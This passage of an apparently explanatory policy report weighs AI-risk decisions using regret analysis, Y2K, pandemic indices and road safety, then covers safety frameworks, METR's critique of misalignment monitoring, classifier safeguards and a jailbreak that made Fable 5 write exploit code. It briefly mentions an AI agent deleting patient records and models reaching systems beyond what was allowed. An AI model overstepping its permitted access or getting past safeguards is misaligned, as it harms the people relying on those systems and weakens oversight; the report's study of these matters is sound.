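The hospital should therefore harden its systems. Savage, who called regret "loss", gave a practical defence of such a choice. The planner can tell any critic that hardening will never turn out more than £30m worse than the best alternative, which isn't true of the other options. Savage found this argument persuasive only when the chosen option's largest regret is much smaller than the alternatives', as it is here.

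The statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out a flaw in this rule. Adding an option that nobody chooses can change the choice between the others. Suppose a supplier offers the hospital a rebuild with a duplicate site, at a total cost of £68m, £69m or £70m in the three scenarios. The lowest possible cost under severe attacks is now £70m, so the largest regret of hardening rises from £30m to £60m. The largest regret is £63m for the new offer and still £56m for the ordinary rebuild. The hospital would therefore switch from hardening to the ordinary rebuild because of an offer it turns down. Savage compared this to telling a butcher, "Seeing that you have geese, I'll take a duck instead of a chicken". He concluded that the rule was at best a rule of thumb, and by 1972 he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

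### How accurate does the probability have to be?

The hospital can avoid much of this argument by asking which probabilities would change its decision. To keep the algebra short, suppose that attacks will be either mild or severe, and let p be the chance that they are severe. The expected costs in millions of pounds are:

- **Do nothing new:** 5(1 − p) + 400p = 5 + 395p
- **Basic hardening:** 12(1 − p) + 130p = 12 + 118p
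- **Full rebuild:** 61(1 − p) + 100p = 61 + 39p

Hardening beats doing nothing when 12 + 118p is less than 5 + 395p, which is true when p is above 7/277, or about 2.5%. It beats the rebuild when 12 + 118p is less than 61 + 39p, which is true when p is below 49/79, or about 62%.

The planner therefore only needs to know whether p lies between about 2.5% and 62%. Two experts who put it at 5% and 50% disagree by a factor of ten, but they should both recommend hardening. More research on the probability would be useful only if it might move the estimate out of that range.

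For any study that uses probabilities, Lempert and colleagues recommend asking how different the probabilities would need to be to change the conclusion. Regulators call a simple form of this check breakeven analysis. *‘We simply do not know’* gives the example of a cybersecurity rule that costs $100m and brings benefits of anywhere from $150m to $5bn. The rule is worth having wherever in that range the benefits fall. The method doesn't settle the matter when the plausible range includes the breakeven point, as it would if the benefits might be only $50m.

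The same figures can help people who disagree more strongly. Suppose the hospital's finance director puts p at 1% and would rather do nothing, while its head of security puts it at 70% and wants the rebuild. Hardening costs only about £4m more than doing nothing by the director's estimate, and only about £6m more than the rebuild by the head of security's. Each would expect the other's preferred option to cost far more than hardening. Savage proposed that groups choose the option that minimises the largest loss any member expects. He also saw that this method is undemocratic, since one person's opinion counts as much as the same opinion held by fifty, and that members could exaggerate their views to influence the result.

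### Robust decision making

The costs in the hospital's table are guesses too. Robust decision making, the method Lempert and colleagues describe, tests plans against many more possibilities. Analysts use a computer to generate hundreds or even millions of scenarios, each combining a guess about how the world works with a possible strategy. They calculate each strategy's regret by the standards of the various people involved and look for one with small regret in most futures. Then they search for futures in which it fails and try to improve the strategy. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) argues that relying on predictions can be dangerous when the world is changing fast.

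The hospital could begin with its backups. If intruders destroyed them, hardening would cost £300m under severe attacks instead of £130m. Hardening would then be the best choice only if p were between about 6.5% and 20%, and its largest regret would rise from £30m to £200m. Because the plan depends so heavily on the backups surviving, keeping one copy disconnected and practising how to restore it may be worth more than a better forecast of attacks.

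A robust choice can be expensive or drastic. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) built 100 different models of the climate and the economy from published research and compared policies by their largest regret. This comparison favoured faster cuts in emissions.

Lempert and colleagues warn that their method is most vulnerable when the scenarios are not varied enough. They would rather include some impossible futures than leave out one that matters, since analysts can later remove a doubtful scenario if the decision depends on it. People must still decide how much regret they can accept and whose standards count, because these choices cannot be computed.

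### Low-regret measures

A low-regret measure costs little if the danger proves small and helps a lot if it proves large. Compared with doing nothing, basic hardening costs the hospital an extra £7m if attacks stay mild and saves £270m if they become severe. Much of the Five Eyes agencies' advice consists of low-regret measures, so organisations could sensibly follow it without believing the agencies' forecast.

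Whether the label applies depends on who is paying. An extra £7m may be minor for a hospital network but ruinous for a village clinic. The label also doesn't reflect how much danger remains. Even with hardening, severe attacks would cost the hospital £130m, so it still has to decide whether and when to do more.

### When waiting helps

Information can be worth paying for, but only up to a limit. If p is 20%, hardening has an expected cost of £35.6m. If the hospital could learn for certain which scenario was coming, it would do nothing in the mild case and rebuild in the severe one, for an expected cost of £24m (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 100). A perfect forecast is therefore worth at most £11.6m, and a real study is worth less.

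That calculation assumes that no severe attacks begin during the study. Suppose the study takes a year, during which the hospital does nothing, and severe attacks, if they are coming, might begin before the year is over. Attacks that began that early would cost £400m instead of £100m. If the chance of such an early start is more than about 19%, waiting has a higher expected cost than hardening at once. The hospital can also harden now and study the rebuild in the meantime, which is usually better than doing only one of them.

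Information also loses its value if it comes too late to use. A rebuild that takes two years will not help against attacks that arrive in one. A study of whether to publish a model's weights is useless once they are public. Until 2023, official guidance told US regulators to consider deferring a decision when they lacked data, while noting that delay has costs. *‘We simply do not know’* points out, however, that the missing information that makes people want to wait also prevents them from calculating what waiting will cost.

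### Plans with triggers

A planner who can't tell which future is coming can decide in advance how to respond to signs of each one. When Lempert and colleagues applied their method to global economic development and the environment, they found no fixed strategy was robust, so they turned to strategies that change as events unfold. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives the example of a "safety valve" in climate policy, which makes sure emissions fall but relaxes the effort if it becomes too expensive.

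For AI, such a plan often takes the form "if a model can do X, then do Y". The hospital might plan to start the rebuild if independent testers report that an open-weight model can take over a defended network without human help. To be useful, the plan must also specify who checks the reports, who gives the order, and where the money will come from. This is easier to agree on beforehand than in an emergency, and people who disagree about whether the event will happen can still agree on what to do if it does.

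The hospital can use the earlier algebra to help set the trigger for rebuilding. If it has already hardened its systems and can reuse that work in the rebuild, a false alarm would cost it an extra £49m (61 − 12) and a missed warning an extra £30m (130 − 100). Rebuilding is then worthwhile only if the signal raises the chance of severe attacks above 49/79, again about 62%.

Timing may matter more than the exact threshold. Open-weight models are only months behind the frontier. If the rebuild takes two years, a hospital that waits for an open-weight model to pass the test will probably be late, and one that acts when a frontier model passes may be late too. It would do better to split the rebuild into stages, starting design work and contracts at an early sign and delaying expensive purchases until the evidence is stronger. The trigger also needs careful wording. One that mentioned only "a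 hardened network" would already have been met by December 2026, when AISI reported GPT-6.2 Astra's success against a network with no staff defending it.

Leading AI developers already set capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that these thresholds mostly govern each company's internal actions, so in a crisis companies, governments and the operators of essential services would not know one another's plans. Mengesha proposes a public registry where they would all file if-then plans for a shared set of scenarios, including the resources they would commit. The registry's staff could then look for gaps, such as two organisations that each expect the other to act. Members might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their trigger was met.

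The registry is only a proposal, and Mengesha describes several reasons why triggers fail. False alarms damage their credibility and create pressure to loosen them, while a threshold that is too high lets harm build up unnoticed. Without continued funding for good measurements, monitoring becomes an occasional check. Companies also resist firm triggers because they limit what managers can do later, when a competitor may be gaining on them. The bond addresses this last problem. A company could still argue that its trigger had not quite been met, though clear public tests would make that harder.

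### Failures missing from the table

The approaches so far all depend on a list of scenarios. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes decision theory as the study of choice among "known unknowns", which leaves out whatever nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that for frontier AI people can't list all the relevant events. It suggests systematically inventing plausible catastrophes, then estimating the probability and losses of each. That would make the list longer, but nobody could know when it was complete.

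The hospital's table covers only attacks, so it has no column for an AI agent that deletes patient records while tidying a database, or for a faulty patch like the one Microsoft blamed for its November outage. People have seen failures like these before, but other failures will be new.

Without reliable probabilities, there is reason to prefer measures that help against many different failures. A hospital's offline backups can restore records after an attack, a mistaken deletion or a fire, and staff who have practised working on paper can keep treating patients whatever has stopped the computers. A filter that recognises one family of malware helps only against that malware. Jackson (2026) makes a similar case for whole countries in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. Jackson expects "normal AI accidents" that nobody can fully foresee, and treats resilience as a hedge that is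 useful in many futures between abundance and catastrophe, and more useful the worse the accidents are.

If two measures look equally good in the table, the hospital should therefore choose the one whose usefulness depends less on the cause of the trouble. But a general measure such as keeping backups can only restore a patient's records, not make them private again once a thief has published them, so the hospital also needs protection aimed at theft.

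## What do earlier preparations for uncertain dangers show?

Governments and companies have prepared for uncertain dangers before, and even afterwards it has often been hard to tell how much the preparations helped. Computers had little trouble at the start of 2000, but people still disagree about whether the repairs made beforehand were worth their enormous cost. The United States came first in a ranking of pandemic preparedness but did badly in the pandemic that followed. American roads became much safer, but nearly 1.5 million people had died on them before Congress set national safety standards for cars.

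### The year 2000 computer problem

In the 1950s and 1960s, computer memory was so expensive that programmers stored years as two digits, such as 98 for 1998. They expected the problem this would cause in 2000 to disappear as organisations updated their systems, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. But many old programs were still running in the 1990s. A program that subtracted one two-digit year from another would calculate that someone born in 1960 was 39 years old in 1999 (99 − 60) and −60 in 2000 (00 − 60). It might then fail to pay that person's pension.

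The fault, known as Y2K, was simple, but nobody knew how many programs and microchips contained it or whether one failure would set off others. The committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, said in June 1998 that he didn't know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*.

Programmers searched millions of lines of code for dates. They rewrote some years with four digits and handled others by adding a rule for interpreting two digits, such as reading 00 to 49 as 2000 to 2049. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, puts American spending at about $100 billion. Worldwide estimates range from around $300 billion, in The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, to $500 billion. These figures are rough, partly because some of the money went on new equipment that organisations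 would have bought later anyway.

When the date changed, people reported hundreds of faults, but none caused serious disruption. Some credit card companies charged customers twice, payments from the American health programme Medicare were late, and Hong Kong's futures exchange had an outage.

### Were the repairs worth the money?

The Senate committee concluded that the spending had been necessary, although it had spent nearly two years urging organisations to prepare and so was partly judging its own advice. The economist John Quiggin disagreed, arguing in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money was wasted, since countries and organisations that did much less also had little trouble. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999. Many small businesses and schools made no repairs and had few problems when they reopened in January.

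Quiggin also thinks people could have predicted this. Many organisations began their financial year 2000 during 1999, so their accounting systems had to handle 2000 dates early. The consultancy Gartner had expected 35% of failures to happen in 1999, but nobody reported a critical system failure that year. Quiggin would have repaired the critical systems and fixed the others only if they failed.

Defenders of the repairs have several replies. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) points out that developing countries depended less on technology and were more used to coping when it failed. The Senate committee adds that countries that started late did more work in the last two months of 1999 than observers realised, using tools and experience from countries that had started early. Some organisations switched to manual operation or set their clocks back. Failures also went unreported, and Bennett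 said many people abroad were too embarrassed to mention theirs, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

Quiggin considers the first reply absurd for Italy, where computers were widespread, and asks why Australia didn't also borrow other countries' work. That is a good question for Australia, but not every country could have waited for another to do the work first.

Italy repaired some of its critical systems, so its experience can't show what would have happened without any repairs. It is better evidence about the extra spending elsewhere, and on that point Quiggin has the stronger case. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2–3% of the chips built into other equipment would fail. Tests at the end of 1999 put the figure at 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Internet Scout's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* records that the committee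 had also predicted the most serious effects would be abroad. The committee was surprised when they weren't.

The Y2K fault was real. In surveys taken before the date change, more than 70% of companies said they had already experienced Y2K failures. Hardly anyone outside the companies had noticed them, which suggests that staff could usually fix such failures quickly. Repairs to large financial systems were probably worthwhile, but much of the checking of lifts, fax machines and vending machines probably wasn't.

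### Why successful preparation can look unnecessary

When people prepare well for a danger and nothing happens, it is hard to tell whether the preparation worked or the danger was always small. Suppose someone in 1999 thought the Y2K bug was equally likely to be serious or trivial. In a country that had made thorough repairs, the chance of a quiet New Year might be 90% if the problem was serious and 99% if it was trivial. A quiet New Year should then raise this person's probability that the problem was trivial only from 50% to 52% (0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.90)).

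A country that had made no repairs would provide much better evidence. If a serious problem would have left it only a 10% chance of a quiet New Year, a quiet one should raise the probability that the problem was trivial to 91% (0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.10)). These figures are invented, but they show why the argument over Y2K depends so heavily on how much repair work countries like Italy actually did.

A better test would have been to copy some unrepaired systems, set their clocks forward, and count the serious failures. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, looked for hard data of this sort before the date change. His paper *The Millennium Bug: Reasons not to Panic* (Anderson, 1999) came out on 11 December 1999 and examined the systems of the university's more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, which resembled small and medium-sized businesses. Anderson complained that many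 organisations had spent a fortune on the problem but refused to share what they had found.

Few people had a reason to find out whether the Y2K response was worthwhile. Quiggin explains that managers who recommended waiting could expect blame, and perhaps a lawsuit, if anything failed, while those who recommended a full repair were safe because a New Year without failures would look like success. Afterwards, the Australian government's report on an estimated A$12 billion of national spending was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits. Looking back years later in *Y2K*, Quiggin found almost no serious peer-reviewed research on whether the response had been worthwhile.

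Planners can avoid some of this by arranging a comparison in advance. Suppose a government can afford to strengthen the computer systems of 50 out of 200 hospitals in the first year. It could choose the 50 at random and compare them with the other 150. But if only 2% of hospitals normally suffer a severe attack each year and the work achieved nothing, the government should expect one attack among the 50 and three among the 150. Severe attacks are too rare to show quickly whether the work helped. The government would learn more by staging practice attacks on both groups and measuring how many succeed and how long each hospital takes to restore its records.

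### The best-prepared country in the world

In October 2019, a few months before the COVID-19 pandemic, two American organisations, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, published the first Global Health Security Index. They scored 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to disease outbreaks. NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019) reported an average score of 40.2 out of 100 and warned that no country was fully prepared. The United States came first with 83.5, according to NTI's *Risky Business*.

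COVID-19 then killed Americans at a higher rate than people in most other rich countries, and early studies suggested that the index was misleading. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared countries' scores with their reported deaths up to July 2020. It found a correlation of 0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1, a weak tendency for countries with higher scores to report more deaths.

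Two things distort this comparison. Countries with good laboratories and records count a larger share of their COVID-19 deaths, so good preparation can make a country's figures look worse. Richer countries also tend to have higher scores and older populations, and the disease was far more dangerous to old people.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for differences in testing and age across 183 countries. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above what would be normal, because these depend less on testing. They then divided each country's excess deaths by the COVID-19 deaths it would have had if people of each age had died at the American rate. Suppose two countries each have one excess death per 1,000 people. At American rates, the older country would have had two deaths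 per 1,000 and the younger one 0.5. Their ratios are 0.5 and 2, so the older country did four times better on this measure.

Before the age adjustment, the correlation between scores and excess deaths was 0.11, too weak to distinguish from chance. Afterwards it was −0.39, so countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths, but this accounts for only about 15% of the differences between countries. Even on the age-adjusted measure, the United States came 41st out of 57 high-income countries.

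The improvement also depends on the source of the death estimates. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre. When they switched to estimates from the World Health Organization or The Economist, the link with the overall score disappeared. Some of the researchers also worked for NTI, which helps produce the index, though they reported this unfavourable result themselves.

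Other studies also indicate that the early results were misleading. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found that the link between scores and deaths went from slightly positive to slightly negative as the researchers corrected first for missing data and then for age. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (Markovic, Salom and colleagues, 2022) also attributes the puzzle largely to misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks.

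It is less clear that the preparations behind a high score saved lives. In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied 59 countries. Countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the link weakened when the researchers looked at advanced and emerging economies separately. They concluded that the index mostly reflects a country's broader capacity, including its wealth and institutions. But a modest effect is harder to detect in smaller groups, so the study doesn't rule out a benefit from preparation.

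### Scores and the ability to act

The Global Health Security (GHS) Index relies on public information, so it is better at recording whether a country has a plan or a laboratory than at predicting whether its leaders will use them well. In the United States, official rules delayed diagnostic testing, states adopted different measures, and the public received mixed messages. The index later noted that the country had the lowest possible score for public confidence in government.

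Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, argue that a country needs such capacities but also effective leadership and public trust. The results of Ledesma and colleagues fit this view. The part of the index covering political and social conditions had the strongest link with lower mortality, and was the only part whose link held across all three sets of death estimates. A country's score for practising its response plans had no clear link with mortality, though a public record that an exercise took place doesn't show whether anyone learned from it.

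Stoto and colleagues still defend the indices, which they say were meant to find gaps, not to predict deaths. Their defense is reasonable, because a government can use a low score for laboratories to decide what to build, even if a high score doesn't guarantee a good response. But it is a mistake to treat a high total as proof of safety, and people could make the same mistake with any score of readiness for AI. For example, a hospital can get full marks for having backups and then find out during an attack that nobody knows how to restore them.

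### Cars before seat belts

Cars killed people steadily from the start, with no single moment of danger like the year 2000, and society adapted over decades. The Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026) gives the American figures up to 2024, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) adds an estimate for 2025.

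| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 13,253 | 24.08 |
| 1961 | 36,285 | 4.92 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 1972 | 55,600 | 4.41 |
| 2014 | 32,744 | 1.08 |
| 2021 | 43,230 | 1.38 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 36,640 | 1.10 |

Americans already had more than ten million vehicles in 1921, but it was 1966 before Congress passed the law that led to national car safety standards. New cars had to have seat belts from 1968, but no state required adults to wear them until New York did in 1984. States tightened many of their drink-driving laws only in the 1980s.

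*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* uses road safety as a model for adapting to AI. It notes that deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing, and credits measures such as seat belts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving. These measures surely helped. At the 1966 death rate per mile, about 183,000 people would have died on American roads in 2025, instead of 36,640.

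However, the traffic death rate per mile had already fallen by 77% between 1921 and 1966, before national standards. Better roads, better brakes and more experienced drivers probably explain much of that. The rate fell by another 80% between 1966 and 2025, but the new laws can't explain all of that decline, since the rate had also fallen without them. The laws may still have come at an important time, because the rate had risen by 12% in the five years before 1966.

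Speed limits got a better test in 1974, when Congress imposed a national limit of 55 miles per hour to save fuel during the oil crisis. Americans drove 2.5% fewer miles than in 1973, but traffic deaths fell by 16%. Lower speeds are a likely cause, though expensive fuel may also have changed who drove and when.

Road deaths quadrupled between 1921 and 1972 because people drove 23 times as far, even though each mile became much safer. The same could happen with AI agents. If each task becomes one-fifth as likely to cause harm but people assign twenty times as many tasks, the total harm quadruples. Road safety has also worsened at times. The death rate rose by about a quarter between 2019 and 2021 and did not return to its earlier level until 2025.

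### Which lessons apply to AI

The three cases differ from AI, and from each other, in ways that affect what one can learn from them.

| | Deadline | Fault | Adversary | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 | Known exactly | Known, but not every place it occurred | None | Several years |
| Pandemic | Unknown | General type known, particular virus unknown | None, though viruses evolve | Years beforehand, weeks once it starts |
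| Road safety | None, since the harm was continuous | Learned from crashes | None | Decades |
| Advanced AI | Unknown | Partly known | Criminals and spies who adapt | Perhaps months for hacking, unclear for other dangers |

Of these cases, Y2K is the least like AI. A huge campaign to repair programs made sense partly because everyone knew when the problem would hit and each repair would last. PHP2Shell also had a known fix, but hackers were looking for unpatched servers, and PHP soon needed more fixes.

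Quiggin's approach of waiting for failures suits only those that people notice quickly and can reverse easily, such as an AI agent putting the wrong date on an invoice. A hospital may not notice the theft of medical records for months and can never undo it. Quiggin's advice to concentrate on critical systems applies more widely, since few organisations can protect everything at once.

The pandemic is more like the risks from AI because nobody knew when it would come or exactly what form it would take. Its main lesson was that a plan does little good unless people can carry it out. That probably matters even more against hackers, who can look for whatever the plan leaves out. Organisations should therefore test their defences with surprise exercises and let the testers try another method when one fails.

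Road safety supports the earlier case for measures that work whatever causes the harm. A seat belt protects a passenger whether the driver was drunk, the road was icy or the brakes failed. Road safety also shows the value of counting harm consistently for decades, which nobody yet does for AI. Aviation safety programs collect reports of near misses as well as crashes.

The slow pace of road safety improvements is the part of that history that applies least to AI. Engineers and lawmakers could learn from one crash after another because each killed only a few people and cars changed little from year to year. AI models can change substantially within months, and a single failure could affect millions of people at once, so waiting for accidents before fixing problems could do far more harm than it did on the roads.

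## Should dangerous capabilities be held back, and does that work?

Developers and governments held back dangerous AI capabilities several times in 2026, but usually only for months. Whether a delay helps depends largely on what defenders do in the meantime. The mildest measures are tests that companies use to decide when to take more care. Stronger ones limit who may use a model, and the strongest would slow the development of new models. Stronger measures can prevent more misuse, but they also deny more benefits to people who would use the models well.

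### Thresholds chosen in advance

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer has promised to act, for example by adding safeguards or postponing a release. Companies list their thresholds and promises in a document called a safety framework. To set a threshold, a company picks a harm, such as a novice making a biological weapon, and works out what abilities a model would need to make that harm much more likely. It then designs tests for those abilities and runs them before release. If the model shows those abilities, or testers can't rule them out, the company applies the protection it promised. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber "critical" under a framework of this kind.

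A company should make such promises early, because its managers may be under pressure to release the model by the time the test results arrive. But the company is still judging its own model, since it chooses the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results.

Some American states now regulate these frameworks. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets its thresholds for catastrophic risk, how it will reduce that risk, whether outsiders check its assessments, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The company chooses the thresholds itself, so it can comply even if its framework is lax. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that, from 1 January 2027, New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks. A similar law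 takes effect in Illinois at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in July that the Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which start in 2028.

In its June *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed going further at the federal level. Large developers would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and the automation of AI research. They would publish a risk report every six months, and an outside evaluator would read the unredacted version and publish an opinion of it. A government agency might eventually be able to fine a company or stop it from releasing more models, possibly only with a court's approval. Anthropic acknowledges that there are not yet enough qualified evaluators. Because companies might shop around for a lenient one, it suggests assigning evaluators at random in the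 most important cases.

In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims nobody intended) was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

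Anthropic deserves some credit for showing unpublished material to a critic. But if its models are safe mainly because they can't yet do enough harm, they will become less safe as they improve. The company's safety thresholds depend on tests that may not detect when a model has crossed them.

### Safeguards on released models

A company that sells access to a model can check what people ask it to do. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes these checks for Claude Fable 5, a public model that shares its underlying system with the more restricted Claude Mythos 5. Smaller AI systems called classifiers scan each conversation for signs of hacking. When a classifier detects any, it blocks Fable 5 from answering and sends the request to a weaker model.

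Users sometimes find a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards. Anthropic therefore sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent. With this "safety margin", a user who gets slightly past the barrier will usually reach only harmless material. A more serious jailbreak might unlock one harmful behaviour, and a "universal" one would unlock a whole class of them. By the end of June, nobody had reported a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to make any model completely resistant.

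A wide margin blocks many innocent requests, because nearly all requests are innocent. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the others. It will block 99 harmful requests and 9,999 innocent ones. Most of the people affected can reword the request or accept a weaker model's answer, but the same kind of false alarm stopped Hugging Face's investigators from using commercial models during July's attack.

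Developers of open-weight models can't rely on classifiers, because users run the model on their own computers and can leave the classifiers out. Developers can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The Next Web reported that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, and that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement (9.5 of 57.5 percentage points).

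The effect was probably small because much of hacking is ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Removing a few documents might work better for a nerve agent recipe, which a model can hardly work out from general chemistry skill. Moonshot published the weights in November, so anyone with a collection of attack material can now try to train the missing knowledge back in. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns that such retraining is cheap and that users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. It proposes letting developers publish a model's weights only after they show that they can manage the risks.

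### Defenders first

A company can give a model only to selected defenders, as a middle option between releasing it publicly and not releasing it at all. In April 2026, Anthropic did this through Project Glasswing. It withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public but gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws in that software before attackers had a similar model. In June, it added about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care (Aydogan, 2026, *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical global infrastructure*).

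After a month, most partners had found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software. Anthropic reports that the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and that the model helped a bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

Repairs have gone much worse in open-source software, which Anthropic searched itself. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public record of this work, which listed 37,966 possible flaws and only 217 fixes on 2 November. In the previous eight weeks, Anthropic had added almost 12,000 possible flaws and 15 fixes to the record.

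The main obstacle was human labour. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying in October that it had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws by hand. It had started sending unchecked reports to maintainers who agreed to receive them, which gave the maintainers more work. By November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 reports, confirmed six as minor flaws, and not yet assessed the rest. Anthropic's results in May were much better. Reviewers had found that 91% of the 1,752 possible flaws they checked were real and 62% were serious. However, the curl results cover only one program, which researchers had already searched thoroughly.

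The count of 217 fixes in Anthropic's record is probably too low. The same VulnCheck researcher found 442 published flaws credited to the company. The record also leaves out repairs that partners made to their own products, such as Mozilla's fixes to Firefox. About 1,650 entries were duplicates of flaws that someone else had reported, and some of those must have been fixed too. Even if all 442 published flaws have patches, they make up only about 1% of the possible flaws, though nobody knows how many of the others are real.

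Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and complained that Anthropic would not release the details behind its figures. Anthropic says that describing unpatched flaws would help attackers, and that researchers normally wait 90 days before publishing. That was a good answer in May, but it is weaker in November for flaws that Anthropic reported in the spring, because the 90 days have passed.

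VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws, and took this as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. As with the quiet start to the year 2000, the low number could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time.

Another figure from Anthropic suggests that owning the code matters more for patching flaws than having a stronger model. Companies using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model available to the public, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were repairing their own code with their own staff, while most open-source projects depend on volunteers. Early access therefore seems to have helped large software companies much more than the volunteers whose code they also use.

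### Early access for governments

Governments also want to see powerful models before criminals do. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told agencies to design secret tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may consult the government about who those partners should be. The public release may come much later. The order also creates a clearinghouse for software flaws and explicitly rules out any mandatory licence for new models.

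Trump had declined to sign a similar order less than two weeks earlier. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the only substantive difference was that the earlier version allowed 90 days instead of 30. In 30 days, officials can test a model and warn the people most at risk, but few flaws are likely to be fixed, because owners typically take longer than that to fix even those that attackers are already using.

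Agencies were supposed to finish the details by 1 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials discussed a draft with AI companies on 4 August and had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The government finalised the framework that month but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train their models to do well or badly on them. There seems to be less reason to keep the public from knowing how officials choose trusted partners or what happens when a model worries them.

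In September, the government asked less of the companies. On the 29th, six of them signed an accord with Trump, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord fits on a single page, and Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The controls are supposed to stop models from hacking or reaching systems they shouldn't, the failure that led to July's attack on Hugging Face. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had until the end of the month to set up safety teams and hire auditors, so there are no results to judge yet.

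### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The United States also tried compulsion in June. On 22 May, Anthropic had said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a public release of models like Mythos Preview. On 9 June, it released Fable 5 with new safeguards, after doubling the staff working on them. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, even those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable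 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the government's action the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

Anthropic later tested weaker models on the same tasks. Several found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the ban denied attackers very little that they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government has not published its own analysis.

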